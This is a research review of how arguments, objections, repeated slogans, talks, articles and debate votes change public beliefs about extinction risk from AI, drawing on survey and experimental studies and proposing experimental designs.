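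Research on false information suggests that a first message can also keep influencing people after it has been corrected. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 effects with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations) but left much of the false belief in place (0.75 to 1.06). Corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for the false claim. Audiences that have spent ten minutes imagining how AI could take over, or why it never could, may similarly be slow to respond to a good objection. But the studies used claims known to be false, so any belief that survived correction was a mistake, whereas nobody knows which side's message about AI risk ought to persist.

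Grace and Young always listed the counterarguments under the argument, and people gave their new estimate a few minutes later. By Miller and Campbell's account, this timing should not have given either side much advantage. Still, the survey cannot rule out that the objections did well partly because they came last.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to six groups.

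| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| 1 | An irrelevant article |
| 2 | The argument alone |
| 3 | The argument, then objections |
| 4 | Objections, then the argument |
| 5 | The argument, then objections with answers |
| 6 | Objections alone |

If group 3 ended with a lower credence than group 2, unanswered objections would have weakened the argument. They would have reversed its effect only if group 3 also ended below group 1. The difference between groups 3 and 4 would measure the effect of order, and group 5 would show whether answering the objections restores the argument's effect. Group 2 should read a longer version of the argument so that all groups read the same amount.

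Researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or over 9,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of persuasiveness as small as O'Keefe's average for non-refutational messages. Far fewer would be enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in the AI Impacts survey. Each group should read several different arguments, since a result from one argument might depend on its particular objections. Half of the participants should give an estimate only after reading, and researchers should assign the answer format at random.

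The counterarguments should include objections that ordinary people raise. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Americans explained why they rejected a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of these respondents, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, 8.8% said AI would be under human control, and 5% said it was not capable of causing harm. Others thought different problems were more important. Like the distraction argument, that objection could lower support for action without lowering credence in the risk, so researchers should ask about both.

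People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument (2026) ran in May and June, 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Researchers should plan to compare people with high and low starting estimates, since an expert figure of 5% should lower the high estimates and raise the low ones.

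To test inoculation, researchers could ask everyone back a week later to read a critic's article. If the answers had protected people, group 5's scores would fall less than group 2's. The article should include some objections that the answers had covered and some that they had not, to show whether people had learned particular replies or become more resistant to critics in general. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with an argument that AI is safe and objections to it. If unanswered objections were just as damaging there, the AI Impacts result would reflect how people read lists of objections rather than a special weakness in the case for AI risk.

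## Repeated claims

In the experiments on objections, participants see an argument once. Outside a study, people more often hear a short claim without an argument, such as "AI could wipe us out" or "AI is just autocomplete", and they hear it many times. People tend to rate a statement as truer because they have seen or heard it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Many experiments have found the effect with trivia, and a few with politically charged claims, but there seems to be no published test with AI risk claims.

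### The standard experiment

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked college students how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, with 20 statements that appeared every time and 40 that were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the others stayed the same. Repetition raised ratings of both true and false statements, so the students became more convinced without getting better at telling true statements from false ones.

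Most later experiments have an exposure phase and a test phase. People first read a list of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is or sorting them by topic. After a delay of minutes or weeks, they rate the truth of a second list, usually half repeated from the first list and half new. Each statement is repeated for some participants and new for others, so if it gets higher ratings when repeated, its content can't be the reason.

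### Why familiar sentences seem true

People process a sentence more easily the second time they read it. The usual explanation is that they notice this ease, called processing fluency, but not its cause, and take it as a sign that the sentence is true. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that even without repetition, people rate statements as truer when the print is easier to read or the speaker easier to understand. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* modelled how long people took to answer, and found that they read repeated questions faster and were biased towards judging them true.

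*Illusory implications* describes a rival explanation from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who thinks that people at first believe any idea they consider and have to reject it afterwards. If he is right, repetition could change what people believe, but if fluency is the whole explanation, people may only be reporting a passing feeling when a researcher asks for a rating.

The preprint *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to argue that trusting familiar claims makes beliefs more accurate when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes errs. Suppose a student thinks two dates for a battle are equally likely, and the teacher gives the right one 90% of the time. After hearing the teacher's date once, the student should be 90% confident in it. After hearing it in two separate lessons, the student should be about 99% confident, because the teacher is unlikely to make the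 same slip twice. This reasoning requires the errors to be independent. A campaigner with a mistaken view of AI will make the same mistake in every speech, so hearing the claim again adds almost no evidence that it is true.

### Repetitions and delay

Hassan and Barber showed people true but obscure trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, the same people rated these statements and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

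| Times seen a week earlier | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, the first exposure raised the average rating by 0.62 points, and the next 26 exposures together added only another 0.61. The differences between 9, 18 and 27 exposures were small enough to be due to chance. Hassan and Barber describe the relationship as logarithmic, meaning each extra exposure adds less than the one before. They also suspect that an hour of reading trivia made people inattentive, which may have enlarged the effect.

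The effect fades with time. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had British participants sort trivia statements by topic and then tested them four times, using different statements each time. They analysed data from 567 people, who rated the truth of each statement from 1 to 7.

| Delay after first reading | Old statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
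| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

About a fifth of the initial effect remained after a month. Measuring opinion minutes after a speaker repeats a slogan therefore captures the effect near its peak.

A 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies found no such decline. It put the average effect at about half a standard deviation whether the delay was minutes or weeks, but it mostly compared separate studies that used different tasks. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) also point out in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* that 23 of the 51 studies did not report how much people's ratings varied, so the meta-analysis had to use figures from the other studies. The later experiment on delay is better evidence because it followed the same people throughout.

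### Implausible claims, prior knowledge and warnings

Repetition can raise a statement's truth ratings even when people have good reason to reject it. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which this happened with "The earth is a perfect square" and with "The fastest land animal is the leopard", which contradicts what many people know. *The illusory truth effect*, a review by Udry and Barber (2024), extends the finding to fake news headlines and conspiracy beliefs. Someone who gives a higher rating may still disbelieve the statement, having moved only from "definitely false" to "probably false".

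Warnings weaken the effect a little but don't remove it. This is true whether people are told about the effect, told that some of the statements are false, or told that the source is unreliable.

The task people do when they first read a statement may matter more. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, studied advertising claims and found that repetition did not make them more believable when people focused on accuracy. But Hasher's students judged truth every time and still showed the effect. They may have forgotten their earlier ratings after two weeks, whereas people who remember a rating can repeat it. It is probably still worth asking whether a claim is true when first hearing it, but this may not protect someone for long.

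### Climate claims that people already reject

Three-quarters of the 181 studies in the systematic map used trivia, which people have little reason to care about. The closest case to AI risk is *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), which reports two online experiments with Americans. The main analyses covered the participants who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

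Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to climate science. They then saw statements, which the instructions called trivia, for eight seconds each. Some fitted the views of climate scientists, some fitted those of climate sceptics, and the rest were about the weather. For the next 15 minutes, participants read about bread and did visual puzzles. Finally, they rated old and new statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the researchers scored these ratings from 1 to 6.

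| Claims that fit the views of | New, exp. 1 | Repeated, exp. 1 | New, exp. 2 | Repeated, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists | 3.57 | 4.32 | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Climate sceptics | 2.88 | 3.37 | 3.18 | 3.78 |

People trusted the scientists' claims more than the sceptics', but seeing a claim once before raised its rating in both cases. In the second experiment, this moved the sceptics' claims from just below the middle of the scale (3.5) to just above it. Even the 36 people in the group most worried about climate change, whom a standard questionnaire classes as "Alarmed", rated the sceptics' claims 3.50 when they had seen them before and 2.97 when they had not.

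Some people may not have realised which claims were sceptical, so Jiang and colleagues asked participants in the second experiment to classify the claims themselves. Claims that participants identified as sceptical still got higher ratings after repetition (3.14 compared with 2.46). This result is less certain, because one of the two confidence intervals reported for the difference includes zero.

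The paper concludes that repetition helped both kinds of claim to a similar extent, but the scientists' claims gained about a quarter of a point more in both experiments. That gap could easily be due to chance, though the samples were too small to rule out a real advantage for claims that people already accept.

Half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, so a higher rating was not always an error. The researchers excluded 124 of the 296 people who finished, for looking up answers or failing a check meant to catch bots. The experiments did not test whether anyone's overall view of climate change changed, and a person can find one sceptical claim more plausible while remaining just as worried about the climate.

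### From factual statements to forecasts about AI

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tests repetition in simulated social media with language models in place of people, so it cannot replace an experiment on a human audience. It also points out that most studies of people measure only judgements of truth, so they cannot rule out mere exposure, in which people judge familiar things more favourably in general.

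There are good reasons to expect repetition to have some effect on how people judge short claims about AI. Researchers usually test repetition with trivia that participants are unlikely to know, and nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe either. The climate experiments also suggest that people who already have an opinion on a subject can still be affected.

The effect of repetition on anyone's credence is much harder to predict. "AI could cause human extinction" means only that extinction is possible, so someone may rate the claim "definitely true" and still put the probability of extinction at 0.1%. If repetition raised someone's rating from 4 to 5 out of 6, their credence might not have changed. Repeating a numerical claim, such as the experts' 5%, could raise low estimates and lower high ones.

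Repetition should have the same effect on dismissive slogans as on alarming ones. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI is just a tool" are both short and easy to repeat. Neither offers evidence, and fluency doesn't favor whichever is closer to the truth. A headline such as "Experts doubt that AI will kill everyone" may help both sides, because it repeats the alarming claim it disputes. Hassan and Barber cite a study in which the effect of repetition persisted despite an initial qualifier that cast doubt on the statement.

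If repeating slogans about AI has the same effect as repeating trivia, a side gains much more from being heard at all than from dominating the coverage. People rated a statement they had seen 27 times only 0.09 points higher than one they had seen nine times. The comparison with trivia is rough because the standard experiment repeats the exact wording, while journalists and campaigners usually paraphrase.

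### Hearing a whole argument again

Repeating an argument makes it easier to process, but it also gives people another chance to think about the reasons. In a 1979 study, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students the same persuasive message one, three or five times. Agreement rose at first and then fell. Early repetitions seem to help people take in the reasons, while later ones seem to bore them and make them look for objections.

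A careful listener could reasonably change their mind after hearing a complicated argument a second time. Someone who missed how a system's goals could lead it to resist shutdown may now follow that step, or may notice a premise they had accepted too quickly. Once they fully understand the argument, hearing it again should make no difference.

Repeating a claim can also make listeners distrust the speaker. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, with the sentence "microcredits reduced poverty in emerging nations" appearing one, three, five or seven times. Koch and Zerback's analysis found that repetition made the sentence seem truer, but also made readers see it as an attempt to persuade them, trust the founder less and believe the sentence less. The trivia experiments had no persuader,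 so they may overstate how much an AI company or campaign group gains from repeating a claim. In advertising, a meta-analysis found that attitudes improved for about ten exposures and then got worse.

### Several speakers or one source

Hearing a claim from several people can be evidence for it if they reached it independently. Suppose a listener thinks an AI risk claim is 10% likely to be true. A researcher who has studied the question endorses it, and the listener thinks such a person would be 60% likely to do so if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the listener's credence rises to 18%. A second researcher who reached the same view independently would raise it to 31%.

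If the second speaker is a journalist quoting the first researcher, the credence should stay at 18%. Many real cases fall in between, because speakers have read the same books and talked to one another. If there is a probability *c* that the second speaker merely copies the first, and otherwise judges independently, then the likelihood ratio of the second endorsement is

(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.6) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.3).

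With *c* at one half, the ratio is 1.23, and the second endorsement raises the credence only from 18% to 21%.

Sceptics who dismiss AI risk need the same scrutiny. Ten columnists who call it science fiction may have reached that view independently, or they may all be relying on the same article. Listeners should ask how each one came to the view, because repetition makes a claim familiar and increases its fluency whether it comes from ten experts or one.

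### Alarms that do not come true

Warning fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after earlier alarms have proved false. It occurs because people have compared the warnings with what happened, not because the words have become familiar. Sometimes they are right to discount the next warning.

Suppose a commentator announces each January that AI will cause a disaster that year. A listener thinks the commentator is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose alarms come true half the time, or an alarmist, whose alarms come true 1% of the time. The chance of three years without a disaster is 12.5% if the commentator is a good forecaster and 97% if the commentator is an alarmist. After three such years, the listener should lower the probability that the commentator is a good forecaster from 50% to 11%.

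The same three years are almost no evidence against someone who gives AI a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over the period, the chance of three quiet years was about 99.6%. Listeners who remember both people only as repeatedly warning about AI will discount the second person far too much. They should also check whether anyone acted on the warning, because a successful precaution can look like a false alarm afterwards.

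A critic who reassures people each January that AI will not master some task by December, and is wrong three years running, should also lose some credibility. But these mistakes are about capability. A listener could accept that AI is improving faster than the critic expected and still doubt that it will escape human control.

### Rising coverage and rising concern

Suppose two polls a year apart, both using Quinnipiac's wording, show concern about AI rising while news coverage of its dangers doubles. Repetition may have contributed, but AI systems also changed during that year. An accident with a new system would lead to more articles and give people a good reason to worry, so coverage and concern would rise together even without the illusory truth effect. Editors could also be commissioning more stories because readers have become worried.

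Comparing people who follow the news closely with people who don't would not isolate the effect of repetition. Those who follow it closely see the slogans more often, but they also learn more about the events, hear more of the arguments, and may have been more worried to begin with.

Researchers could isolate the effect of repetition by adapting the standard experiment. They would write several alarming slogans and several dismissive ones, show each participant a random half of each kind, and a few weeks later ask them to rate how true all the slogans are. Everyone would have had the same news in the meantime, so any higher ratings for the slogans a participant had already seen would come from repetition. To test whether repetition also affects how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, the researchers could show some participants only the alarming slogans and others only the dismissive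 ones, and then ask both groups for their estimates.

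## Talks, articles and videos that make the case for AI risk

People usually rate the danger from AI higher after hearing or reading a case for AI risk, compared with their own earlier ratings or with those of a control group. Researchers have found this with a public talk, news items and articles written for the purpose, but they have rarely checked whether the change lasts. The most detailed study of a live audience comes from a book talk at Harvard, where newcomers to the subject changed their views most. That study had no control group, and learning is only one possible explanation for the newcomers' larger change.

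### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spent about 13 minutes arguing that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections Kestin had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore grasp human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

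About 180 people came. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey before the event and 113 answered one afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people. The main question, adapted from the expert survey, had seven ranges for the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, counting each answer as the midpoint of its range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

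The median makes the change look large because it can only move by a whole range. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. Unlike the vote shares from the Munk debate, these linked answers also show how individuals changed their estimates. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. If both directions had been equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 8,500 times.

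| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all about the subject, and the totals imply that this person moved up too.

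Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that experts may give more weight to objections such as the one about language models. But if each expert had been as likely to move up as the people who had heard "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none of the ten did. The question also asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments, so an "expert" could be a well-read enthusiast who has never worked on AI.

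Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from what Soares said. Demand effects are a particular worry because the two researchers were the two people on stage, and anonymous answers only reduce these effects. Soares also had a stake in the result, as the speaker and as president of an institute that warns about extinction from AI.

The audience was also unusual. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk did not impress them. If all forty had kept their original answers, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

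The audience's estimates rose even though they heard objections, whereas readers in the AI Impacts survey mostly lowered theirs when the text ended with objections. Soares had the chance to answer, and O'Keefe's results suggest that answered objections don't harm a speaker. But no comparison audience heard the talk without Kestin's questions, so the event doesn't show how the objections affected estimates.

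### Why newcomers moved most

Before the event, estimates did not differ significantly with familiarity, but afterwards the less familiar people gave significantly higher estimates. The simplest explanation of the familiarity gradient is learning, since the arguments were new evidence only to newcomers. But catching up alone would not explain the higher estimates, because it should have left newcomers near the people who already knew the arguments.

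This may have happened because the more familiar people had also read good replies elsewhere that the newcomers hadn't yet seen. Or the newcomers may have overreacted to a skilled speaker. If so, their estimates should have drifted down over the following weeks, but nobody asked them again.

The gradient could also come partly from the timing of the question, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone startled by the talk might conclude that they had known very little beforehand, while someone unmoved by it might say they already knew the arguments. The answers would then partly reflect how much people's views had changed, and a gradient would appear even if real familiarity made no difference.

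Social pressure may also work better on people without a settled view. Newcomers' answers may also have been less stable, although random variation should go both ways, and nine of the 15 people with a little familiarity went up while none went down. A ceiling effect is unlikely, because the familiar groups did not start significantly higher. The groups also contained different kinds of people. A newcomer who spends an evening on a talk with that title may be unusually open to its message, while the well-read part of the audience may include critics who came to argue.

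Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among people with a little familiarity. People whose estimates went up also tended to become surer of them. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people genuinely updated their beliefs, but a listener swayed by a good performance would also feel surer.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a better way to study familiarity, in an experiment on funding for American science. Some participants used an AI tool to write about how funding cuts might affect their own lives. One comparison group used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Another read a moving story about a girl cured by medical research, and could guess the desired answer as easily as those who wrote about the cuts. The researchers preregistered their prediction that less familiar people would change their views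 more, along with the cut-offs for "less familiar". Organisers of a talk on AI risk could take the same precautions and ask people how familiar they are with the subject as they arrive.

### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such risks, tested ten existing articles and videos on 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands in December 2022. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the study, which Alexia Georgiadis wrote. Seven of the items were articles from outlets such as Vox, the Washington Post and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The other three were videos, including a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings and one by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Fifty people saw each item.

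Participants answered two questions before and after reading or watching an item. The first asked them to rank the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. On average, 40% moved AI up their list or added it, with a range of 26% to 64% across items. The second asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in that time, and the mean answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, by 4.8 points on average.

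The ranking question is a weak test of belief. Few people think of AI when asked about extinction (about 7% mentioned it beforehand), but almost anyone who has just read an article about AI and extinction will. The scoring also counted a fall in the ranking or the percentage as "no effect", so the results give the share of people whose awareness rose but not the share whose awareness fell. A reader pointed this out, and Otto replied that the full paper also looked at average changes. Those averages are more useful, but like the Harvard averages, they lack a control group.

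The advantage of video is uncertain because the evidence comes from only three videos. The CNN clip did especially well, which one reader attributed to Hawking's reputation. Another reader noted that most of the clip is an interview with the documentary-maker James Barrat, who speaks very smoothly, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. To isolate the effect of the medium, researchers would have to show some people a video and give others its transcript.

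In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. According to its *AI X-risk in the News*, Yudkowsky's article in Time raised the average estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, the most of any item, and another Time article and one from Fox News raised it by about 4. The group suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. On the ranking question, The Economist came top at 52% and the two Fox items came last at around 30%. But with 50 people per item, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 19 points between the best and worst of seven equally effective items. The Fox video also raised extinction estimates about as much as The Economist did, which doesn't fit the group's explanation.

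Almost every message tested in studies like these appears to make people more concerned about AI risk. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in three English-speaking countries became more concerned after reading any of several stories about AI risks, and more so when the story had an identifiable victim. In a pilot by Wilson, 100 people each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% said afterwards that it had made them more concerned. Wilson didn't measure their concern beforehand but asked them how the text had changed it, so their answers may largely reflect whether they had paid attention. When every message appears to work, the method probably accounts for part of the effect.

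### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna, a student at Oxford, ran a better-controlled test for her master's dissertation, which she describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles said that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful one covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

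The fearful article raised ratings of existential risk most and the hopeful one least. After reading the fearful article, 9% of people rated the risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The fearful article would probably have raised ratings even more if readers had not found it less credible than the others.

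The articles ranked differently on support for a federal agency to regulate AI. All three increased support, and average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work. An advocate who wants support for a policy may therefore gain little by pushing people's estimates of the danger as high as possible.

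The control group rules out some of the problems with the Harvard and Observatory studies, but not demand effects. The study used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone, such as the examples used, might explain the differences. Johanna also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

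Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people to test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, assigned at random, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content differed.

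The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so someone could give a higher rating because they now thought a catastrophe possible, without thinking it more probable.

If extinction headlines distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen compared with the control group.

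| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall in impact supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third experiment. The p-value in that experiment implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. People in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

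This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people care less about bias or misinformation. However, the distraction argument is often about limited resources, such as parliamentary time, research money and newspaper space. Survey respondents can rate both dangers as serious without giving anything up, but a minister with one slot for an AI bill has to choose between them. The experiments did not test that kind of choice.

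### Belief and the will to act

Tests run for campaigners in 2025 and 2026 mostly measured which messages would get people to act, and messages about extinction did badly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four random messages from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children. Existential risk came last overall, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

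Forced choices show only which message people prefer, so a message about extinction could lose every comparison with one about jobs and still make people think extinction is much more likely. Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for groups that want to mobilise the public on AI, argue that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to unprecedented dangers. The rankings are consistent with these explanations but do not test them.

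A randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab in March 2026 had similar results. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post arguing that campaigners should lead with other harms, describes the trial. Participants read about one or more harms from AI, and the researchers then scored their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100 on this index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores appear to be relative to the top theme, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some did more than say they would act.

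None of this contradicts Hoes and Gilardi. People may come to see extinction as a more serious possibility and still not sign anything, because they feel powerless or expect the danger to come much later. Campaigners may also be able to combine themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that conservative and liberal focus groups responded well to a message that began with jobs and harm to children, moved on to OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, and ended with possible catastrophes. The sessions had no control group and did not test the message in another order, so it is unclear whether the sequence made the difference.

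### How large the changes are, and how long they last

In three of the studies, participants estimated the probability of extinction or something close to it, so the results are roughly comparable. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that would move a listener from the average estimate before to the average estimate after.

| Study | Mean before | Mean after | Change (points) | Likelihood ratio |
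|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard talk | 50.5% | 56.9% | +6.4 | 1.3 |
| Observatory's first study | 13.5% | 20.3% | +6.8 | 1.6 |
| AI Impacts, short arguments without objections | about 24% | about 25% | +1.3 | 1.1 |

The Harvard talk and the news items produced almost the same rise in points, but the news items had the stronger effect, because adding seven points to 13.5% takes more evidence than adding seven to 50.5%. All three ratios are small. An argument that multiplies a listener's odds by 1.6 would move someone who starts at 1% to less than 2%. The three studies used different wording, deadlines and answer formats, and none had a neutral control group. The other experiments used rating scales, which cannot be converted into probabilities.

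Nearly all of these changes were measured immediately. Otto says, citing earlier research, that about half of such effects tend to persist, but the Observatory did not follow up with its own participants. Johanna asked people whether they intended to read or talk about AI risk in the next six months, but did not check whether they did. The best evidence on duration is still Alexander's 2016 essay experiment, in which about two-thirds of a small rise in concern remained after a month among readers of his blog who chose to come back. The effect of a talk on newcomers might fade faster, because their friends and newspapers rarely mention the subject, or it might last longer if the talk prompts them to read more.

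## Live debates decided by an audience vote

In a live debate, each side can answer the other in front of the audience, which a talk or an article rarely allows. Organisers often pick the winner by asking the audience to vote before and after the debate. In the best-known debate of this kind on AI risk, support for the claim being debated fell by three percentage points, but random switching or missing ballots could explain the whole fall. Studies of more than a hundred debates on other subjects give some idea of how sides win, but they don't test whether audiences end up closer to the truth.

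### How Oxford-style scoring works

Oxford-style debates take their name from the Oxford Union, a student debating society. Two teams argue for and against a fixed motion, usually with timed opening statements, a discussion and closing statements. The Union votes once, at the end, and the side with more votes wins. Many public debate series instead poll the audience before and after the debate, and the side that gained more support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

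Voting twice prevents a side from winning just because the audience agreed with it from the start. But it also puts that side at a disadvantage, because it has more voters to lose. Suppose a fraction *a* of the yes voters switch to no, and a fraction *b* of the no voters switch to yes. If *y* is the share who voted yes at the start, and everyone votes both times, then

change in yes share = *b* × (1 − *y*) − *a* × *y*.

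If 67% of the audience starts on the yes side, that side has to convert opponents at about twice the rate it loses supporters to break even. If each team wins over 10% of the other's voters, the yes side's share falls by 3.4 points and it loses the debate.

The scoring also rewards insincere voting. A supporter of the no side can vote yes at the start and no at the end, and organisers will count this as a conversion. In an audience of 1,000, 30 such people can produce a three-point swing.

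### The Munk debate on AI

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, as the speakers for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

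Von Wendt's summary of the speakers' positions in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) shows that the two opponents rejected the motion for different reasons. Von Wendt supported the yes side and calls himself heavily biased.

| Question | Tegmark | Bengio | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, in 5–20 years | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
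| Could rogue AI threaten humanity's survival? | Yes | Yes | No, people won't build unsafe AI | No, AI will stay below human level for a long time |
| Could malicious people use AI to threaten it? | Yes | Yes | No, others will have better AI | No, AI won't make existing threats much worse |

Bengio told the audience he had long expected superhuman AI to be far away, but had changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. He also argued that society cannot prepare for a danger it refuses to acknowledge. Tegmark appealed to humility, saying that nobody could just assume superhuman AI would be impossible or safe.

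LeCun answered that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He said engineers would design AI systems to be docile and improve them step by step, much as they do with other technology. Mitchell called the threat science fiction. She argued that computers have no will, and that a truly intelligent system would understand what people really wanted. She also made the distraction argument and pointed out that people in the 1960s had wrongly expected human-level AI soon.

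Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. If those figures cover the same period, they differ by a factor of at least ten million, but voters could only answer yes or no.

Before the 2023 Munk debate on artificial intelligence, 67% of the audience voted yes and 33% voted no. Asked whether the debate might change their minds, 92% said it might, which the moderator called extraordinary and possibly a record for the series. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The video of the debate gives the result as 61% yes. Munk Debates later published a tally of 64%, and its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

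### Four ways to get from 67% to 64%

The table shows four ways a hypothetical audience of 1,000, with 670 voting yes at the start, could produce the official net swing.

| What happens | Switch from yes to no | Switch from no to yes | Skip the second vote | Final yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the no side persuades anyone | 30 | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| 9% of each camp switches at random | 60 | 30 | 0 | 64% |
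| All no voters and over half of yes voters switch | 360 | 330 | 0 | 64% |
| Nobody switches, but more yes voters drop out | 0 | 0 | 150 | 64% |

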